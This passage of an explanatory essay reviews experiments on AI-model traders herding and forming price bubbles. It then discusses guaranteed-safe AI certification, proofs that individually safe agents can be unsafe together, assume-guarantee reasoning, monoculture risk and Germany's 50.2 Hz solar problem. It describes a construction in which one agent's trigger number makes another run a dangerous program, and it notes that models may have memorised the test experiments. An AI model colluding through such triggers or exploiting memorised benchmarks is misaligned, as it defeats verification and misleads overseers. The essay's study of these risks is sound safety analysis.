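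The models followed their own signals in 61 percent of decisions in the first version and 97 percent in the second, compared with 46 and 51 percent for the professionals. The models never copied the crowd, and Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles.

The models' written explanations make this less reassuring. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its signal to value the asset, at 70 if the signal was white and 30 if it was blue. It avoided herding because it overlooked the information in the earlier trades. With those trades included, the correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was right with either signal.

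Hansen and Lee then added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision. These are the results for the second version of the experiment:

| Decision | Professionals | AI models | AI models with guidance on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the private signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Trade on one signal but not the other | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 59% |
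| Never trade | 17% | 0% | 0% |

With the guidance, the models followed the crowd in 47 percent of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15. A trading firm would have an obvious reason to give its models such guidance, so the version that herds is probably closer to what firms would use.

Small changes in wording also affected the models' trades. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed their signals 99 percent of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, this fell to 51 percent, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news or sold on good news.

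### Bubbles among fifteen models

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated an experiment in which people had produced large price bubbles. Six participants forecast an asset's price for 50 periods and earn money for accuracy. The asset pays 3 per period and the interest rate is 5 percent, so its value is 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. The forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05

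If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a mistaken forecast that everyone shares nearly comes true. Each one-unit increase in the average forecast raises the price by 0.95, just below the level of one at which the feedback loop would not settle. A single forecaster has a sixth of that influence.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 AI models, first in markets where all six forecasters used the same model. Five models produced bubbles, four of them in every run, and prices often rose to more than ten times the asset's value. Seven others produced no bubbles but made biased forecasts. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, forecast 60 or very close to it throughout.

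Bubbles were most common among moderately capable models. Weaker models didn't extrapolate price trends strongly enough to cause them, and the strongest calculated the asset's value. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles when it reasoned step by step before answering, but not when the researchers switched that feature off.

In the next experiment, six different models traded in one market. Only two of the six produced bubbles on their own, but about half of the 50 mixed runs had a bubble. Some bubbles appeared after 25 quiet periods, so early calm was a poor predictor of later stability.

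Saxena and colleagues placed one strong model, either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both strong models began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend, which was sensible because a forecast that misses by more than 7 earns nothing. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the others would forecast and earned 536 per period, against 320 for GPT-5 Mini. It also made the bubbles shorter and sharper, while GPT-5 Mini made them more gradual. A safety test on a market of identical Gemini models would have shown perfect stability and missed this behaviour.

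### Why the experiments disagree

An earlier experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), found that language models kept prices close to an asset's value in a setting where people usually create bubbles. Ross and colleagues' models also corrected prices when they had accurate information. These results seem to contradict the bubbles in *Machine Spirits*, partly because participants earned money for different things. A trader who buys an underpriced asset profits when the price recovers, while a forecaster who predicts the true value during a bubble loses money.

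Private information made traders act differently in the herding experiment, because the models followed their own signals and those signals could conflict. It had the opposite effect in the fund experiment, where each model received a reading of the same underlying strength and most readings pointed the same way. Giving AI traders separate sources will do little to make them act differently if the sources all describe the same thing.

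The findings on capability can be reconciled. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike, and in *Machine Spirits* the three steadiest models agreed almost exactly. Their agreement on 60 did no harm because it was the right answer. Similarity becomes dangerous when the shared answer is wrong, or when everyone tries to make the same trade and nobody takes the other side.

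Instructions may matter as much as the choice of model. The same four models almost never herded under one set of instructions but herded nearly half the time under another. Experiments with a single prompt are therefore weak evidence about AI traders in general.

### How far to trust a toy market

Some of the models' training data probably included descriptions of the experiments used to test them. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula in *Machine Spirits*, which was not in its instructions, and four other models reproduced some information about the original study or its results. All three models that forecast 60 were among these five. Saxena and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains their main results, since none of the models had memorised how high the original bubbles went. But a model that recognises a textbook experiment may do better there than in an unfamiliar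 market.

The language models also go out of date quickly. Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro, and developers have since released far more capable ones. A newer model might notice the information in other people's trades without any guidance, which would make it more profitable and more likely to herd.

These simulated markets are best at showing that an outcome is possible and which way a change pushes it, but they are poor at predicting how often it would happen or how large it would be. For example, the threshold of a few hundred agents in Wang and Saxena's market changes with the market's depth and the agents' timing. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), another simulation study, states that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

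The most important open question is whether AI traders herd more as markets fall. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested this. A suitable test would keep the number of traders fixed, vary how many different models they use, and raise volatility partway through. The mixed market in *Machine Spirits* comes closest, but it covers only one combination of models, and that combination was less predictable than most of the single-model markets.

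## Does the precedent apply to AI systems certified under one world model?

The experiments with AI traders show only how particular systems behaved in particular markets. Some researchers would rather prove limits on what an AI system can do before anyone uses it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how this might work.

### World model, specification and verifier

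Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings that predicts what each of its actions would lead to.
- The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example that a self-driving car never hits a pedestrian.
- The verifier checks the system against the other two and produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

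The guarantee limits the probability of harm, provided the world behaves as modeled. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in 100,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 99 percent.

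They expect much of the cost to be one-off, because once developers have a good specification and a method of verification, certifying another system should be cheap. This is an advantage, but also a reason to expect many systems to share a world model.

Dalrymple went on to lead a programme on these ideas at ARIA, a British government research agency, with £59 million in funding according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could run things like energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into open-source verification tools, cancelled a planned funding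 call for physical systems under software control, and turned to cybersecurity. Energy grids and supply chains remain longer-term aims, so the use of many AI systems certified under one world model is still mostly hypothetical.

The new tools would give modellers a common language. That is less risky than a common model, because two teams can write different assumptions in the same language. But another aim of the programme is for teams to build on one another's verified components, which would spread the assumptions those components contain.

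### Correct certificates that fail together

Suppose a wholesaler has 10,000 spare packs of a drug. A hospital buys an AI system that orders 100 extra packs when deliveries look uncertain, and its certificate guarantees that the hospital won't run out. The proof assumes that other hospitals will leave at least 100 packs, which they always did when managers ordered by hand.

If 100 hospitals use the system, they order exactly the 10,000 packs the wholesaler can supply, and the guarantee holds. With 101 hospitals, the orders come to 10,100 and at least one hospital goes short. With 200, the wholesaler can fill only half the orders. No system has malfunctioned, and each proof still correctly shows what follows from its assumption. But whether the assumption is true depends on how many hospitals use the system, and a certificate for one system treats the other users as part of a fixed environment.

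Dalrymple and colleagues' definition arguably rules this out, because it requires the world model to cover everything in the surroundings that matters for safety. They also warn that a self-driving car's good record could become a poor guide if human drivers grew more aggressive around such cars. In practice, though, whoever certifies the first system can't know how many others will follow.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. In its construction, one agent sends a number, and another runs a dangerous program if it receives its trigger number. Neither does anything dangerous alone, but together they do if the first agent sends the second's trigger number.

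They also prove that no list of approved agents can allow every safe pair and rule out every dangerous one. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are dangerous together. A stricter list, such as one that excludes every receiver, could still rule out the dangerous pairs, but it would also reject some safe ones. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a similar proof for agents that pool their capabilities, where a forbidden goal requires something from each. These proofs use agents invented as counterexamples, so they don't show how often real systems would be dangerous together.

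A verifier could check all the systems together, but each added system multiplies the number of combined states to check. If each system can be in 1,000 states, two systems have a million combinations and ten have 10³⁰. Testing is easier, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that companies test how agents behave together even if each has passed its own evaluation. However, such tests, like the Bank of England's joint exercise, can cover only a few of the combinations.

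### What a joint certificate would need

Assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from formal verification, avoids checking every combination. Each component comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, write the requirements for one component as two implications:

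safe state and acceptable input → safe next state

safe state → output that keeps the guarantee

Engineers can then combine the components if the guarantees, along with any assumptions about the world outside the group, imply every component's assumption.

The 200 hospitals fail this test. A system that orders 100 packs needs the other 199 to order no more than 9,900 between them, but their guarantees allow up to 19,900. Suppose instead that every system is guaranteed to order at most 50. Each then needs the others to order no more than 9,950, which is the most that 199 systems can order under the new limit, so all the certificates can be valid at once. But each hospital gets a smaller reserve, and the limit has to fall again if more hospitals join. In 1987, the equivalent would have been a cap on the total sales that portfolio insurers' formulas could require.

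The reasoning must not be circular. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) gives the example of two components that each guarantee a positive output as long as their input is positive. If each one's output is the other's input, each component's assumption depends on the other's guarantee, so neither output has been proved positive.

The same thing would happen if each hospital's system limited its order to 50 packs only as long as the others did. Everyone ordering 50 would be consistent with that rule, but so would everyone ordering 500. Making each system's limit depend on what the others ordered the day before removes the circularity. If they all start at 50, they all stay there. But a single faulty system that orders 500 would then lift the limit for all the others. A limit that applies to each system regardless of what the others order is much safer.

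### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem in machine learning, where using a model can change the outcomes it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if, on the data its use produces, no other model would predict better. Retraining a stable model on that data leaves it unchanged.

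Their main example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In terms of loans, suppose 70 percent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast 50 percent, and each point added to the forecast raises the true rate by a quarter of a point. A forecast of 70 percent produces a default rate of 75 percent. The bank retrains its model and forecasts 75, which produces 76.25, and the process settles at about 76.7 percent:

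50 + 20 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 76.7

This is the feedback gain formula with a gain of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the model's effect on the data is weak enough and its measure of error is smooth and strongly convex. Otherwise, retraining may never converge.

A world model shared by many certified systems would likewise have to stay accurate once all of them are in use. But an accurate model can still lead to bad outcomes. At the stable point, the bank's forecast is exactly right, yet more people default than if it had kept its first forecast. Traders in the VaR model also forecast volatility correctly and still have to sell. A stable model may also predict worse than the alternatives. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error, when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce.

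Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model always has the same effect. This assumption fails when adoption is growing, so a world model that was stable with 50 users would need checking again at 500.

### A hundred systems with one flaw

A shared world model can also make systems fail together when they have no effect on one another. Suppose 100 systems each fail on a given day with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly ten systems fail is:

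(number of ways to choose 10 systems from 100) × 0.001¹⁰ × 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷

If each of 100 systems has a 0.001 chance of failing, and every failure comes from one flaw they all share, then either all of them fail or none do, so the chance of at least ten failures is also 0.001.

| Source of failures | Average failures per day | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
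| All independent | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1% of each system's risk from a shared flaw | 0.1 | 9.4% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All from a shared flaw | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

A day with ten failures would occur about once in 170 trillion years if failures were independent, but about once in three years if the systems shared one flaw. The middle row matters most in practice because even a small shared risk accounts for nearly all of the chance of a mass failure. Anyone who recorded failures for a year would also see almost no difference between the first two rows.

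Dalrymple and colleagues consider whether failures are independent when they discuss backup components. Two detectors that each miss one hazard in 1,000 will both miss only one in a million if their failures are independent. The same question applies to the error term in their guarantee. In the earlier example, the proof left a 1 percent chance of harm over 1,000 steps because the world model might be wrong. If 100 systems use that model, they all share the same 1 percent risk, so their failures are not independent.

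### What carries over from finance

The economist Jon Danielsson, partly in work with Andreas Uthemann, makes the strongest case that AI will repeat the financial pattern. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects most banks to use the same few models and data suppliers, and so to see the same risks and sell at the same time. Such wide reliance on one model, or on models that make the same errors, is called a model monoculture. Regulators would probably use these models too, and could then miss the same dangers as the banks and mistake everyone's agreement for evidence. Danielsson also thinks trust in AI will grow during calm periods, when it performs well, although its knowledge of crises is weakest. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, warned in 2024 that common models and data could make firms' trading and lending more alike.

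Danielsson thinks AI systems may also calm the market by holding their positions or buying when they judge a shock to be mild. Some of the evidence that they could destabilize it is thin. At the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky said that in a simulation, adaptive AI traders needed only about 6 percent of the market to push it into repeated crises. He described the model only briefly, so it is hard to know what the figure depends on.

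Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, point out that AI traders can make different forecasts in normal times while processing market information in much the same way. Their forecasts might converge under stress. If so, a regulator that checked only whether their forecasts differed in normal times would miss the danger.

All of this concerns AI in finance, where firms trade against one another and can lose their capital, so applying it to certified systems in general is an inference. The point about regulators carries over well, since a verifier that uses a faulty world model will approve every system that depends on the fault, but the point about selling spirals applies only if the systems affect one another through something that works like a price.

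Many AI systems are not linked in this way. If two hospitals use the same AI to read scans, a tumour missed at one does not affect patients at the other. A shared flaw could make both systems miss the same kind of tumour, which is serious, but one error would not cause another, as it can in a market crash. Systems that manage drug supplies, roads or electricity grids are more like markets, because what one system takes or adds changes conditions for the rest.

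Economists have studied a milder link in hiring, where firms compete for the same applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can do worse overall by sharing an algorithm, even one that is more accurate than their own separate judgments. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good:

- Both firms use an algorithm that ranks the good applicant first 60 percent of the time, and second or last 20 percent each. The firms take its top two, so one of them hires the good applicant 80 percent of the time.
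- Each firm uses its own recruiters, who rank the good applicant first only 55 percent of the time. If the first firm makes a mistake, the second still has a fresh 70 percent chance of choosing correctly between the two who are left. One of them hires the good applicant 55 + 45 × 0.7 = 86.5 percent of the time.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large such losses can get in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models. A limit on losses in a hiring market also gives little reassurance about a power grid, where a large enough simultaneous failure can bring down the whole system.

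The best technical reply to the worry raised by the financial precedent is that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what others will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving it a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Doing the same for other AI systems would prevent the hospital problem, because the verifier would refuse the certificate if the model allowed for 200 hospitals ordering 100 packs each. But somebody has to choose the range of behaviours. Too narrow a range repeats the mistake of 1987, while hardly any useful system will pass if the range is too wide.

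One good shared model may also be better than many poor ones. If 100 systems share a flaw that has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing on a given day and makes them all fail together, they average 0.01 failures a day. If they are instead independent and each fails one day in 100, they average one failure a day. The shared model is about 1,300 times as likely to cause ten or more failures on the same day, but it is still the better choice unless a mass failure does extra damage equal to about 9,900 separate failures. Extra damage on that scale is implausible for hospital scans but quite possible for a power grid.

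### German solar panels at 50.2 hertz

Germany's electricity grid had this kind of problem without any AI. European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when power stations produce more than people use. According to Michael Döring of the energy consultancy Ecofys, requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006 made generators on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar panels, switch off immediately at 50.2 hertz. The rule made sense for a single rooftop, because switching it off slightly reduces the surplus. Solar power was a negligible part of the supply when it began.

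By 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, with around 70 percent of it, or about 22 gigawatts, on the low-voltage network, although panels rarely all produce at full power. The German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* compares the capacity at risk to 9 to 13 large power stations. The European grid's reserve could cover the loss of only 3 gigawatts.

Suppose these panels are producing 12 gigawatts on a sunny day and a fault elsewhere leaves the grid with 1 gigawatt too much. The frequency reaches 50.2 hertz, all the panels switch off, and the surplus of 1 gigawatt becomes a shortage of 11. If each rooftop produces 10 kilowatts, the reserve can cover the loss of about 300,000 rooftops, so the rule is safe up to roughly that number. As with the hospitals, testing one installation would reveal no problem. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* describes the need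 to test the whole system as well as its components.

FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) was a joint study of the danger by grid operators and the solar industry. New installations had followed different rules since April 2011, but changing the old ones took longer. An ordinance of July 2012 gave grid operators three years to retrofit them. About 90,000 medium-sized installations were due by May 2014, but pv magazine (2014) reported delays because the work involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

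Inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, or switch off at different frequencies. If the 12 gigawatts are split into ten equal groups with different thresholds, the first group removes 1.2 gigawatts, which is enough to end the surplus, and the rest stay connected. Clean Energy Wire reports that the gradual response has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has helped steady the grid.

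Germany didn't need every manufacturer to invent its own rule, because inverters that all follow one gradual rule have a stable combined response, even though they are still a monoculture. This supports joint certification more than variety for its own sake. The engineers also had advantages that financial regulators lack. They could estimate the total capacity, they knew the physics, and inverters don't switch off early in anticipation of others doing so. They found the problem by calculation before it caused a blackout, so the case is good evidence that a rule can be safe alone and dangerous in large numbers, but it doesn't show how bad the result would have been.

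The safety features of guaranteed-safe AI could recreate the problem with the old inverter rule. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring each system for signs that its world model is wrong and handing control to a simple backup if they appear. For one self-driving car, that might mean pulling over. If 10,000 cars in a city share a world model, one unfamiliar event could make them all pull over within minutes and block the roads for ambulances. Staggering the response, as the inverters do, would keep traffic moving, but some cars would have to keep driving on a model that their monitors had flagged as wrong.
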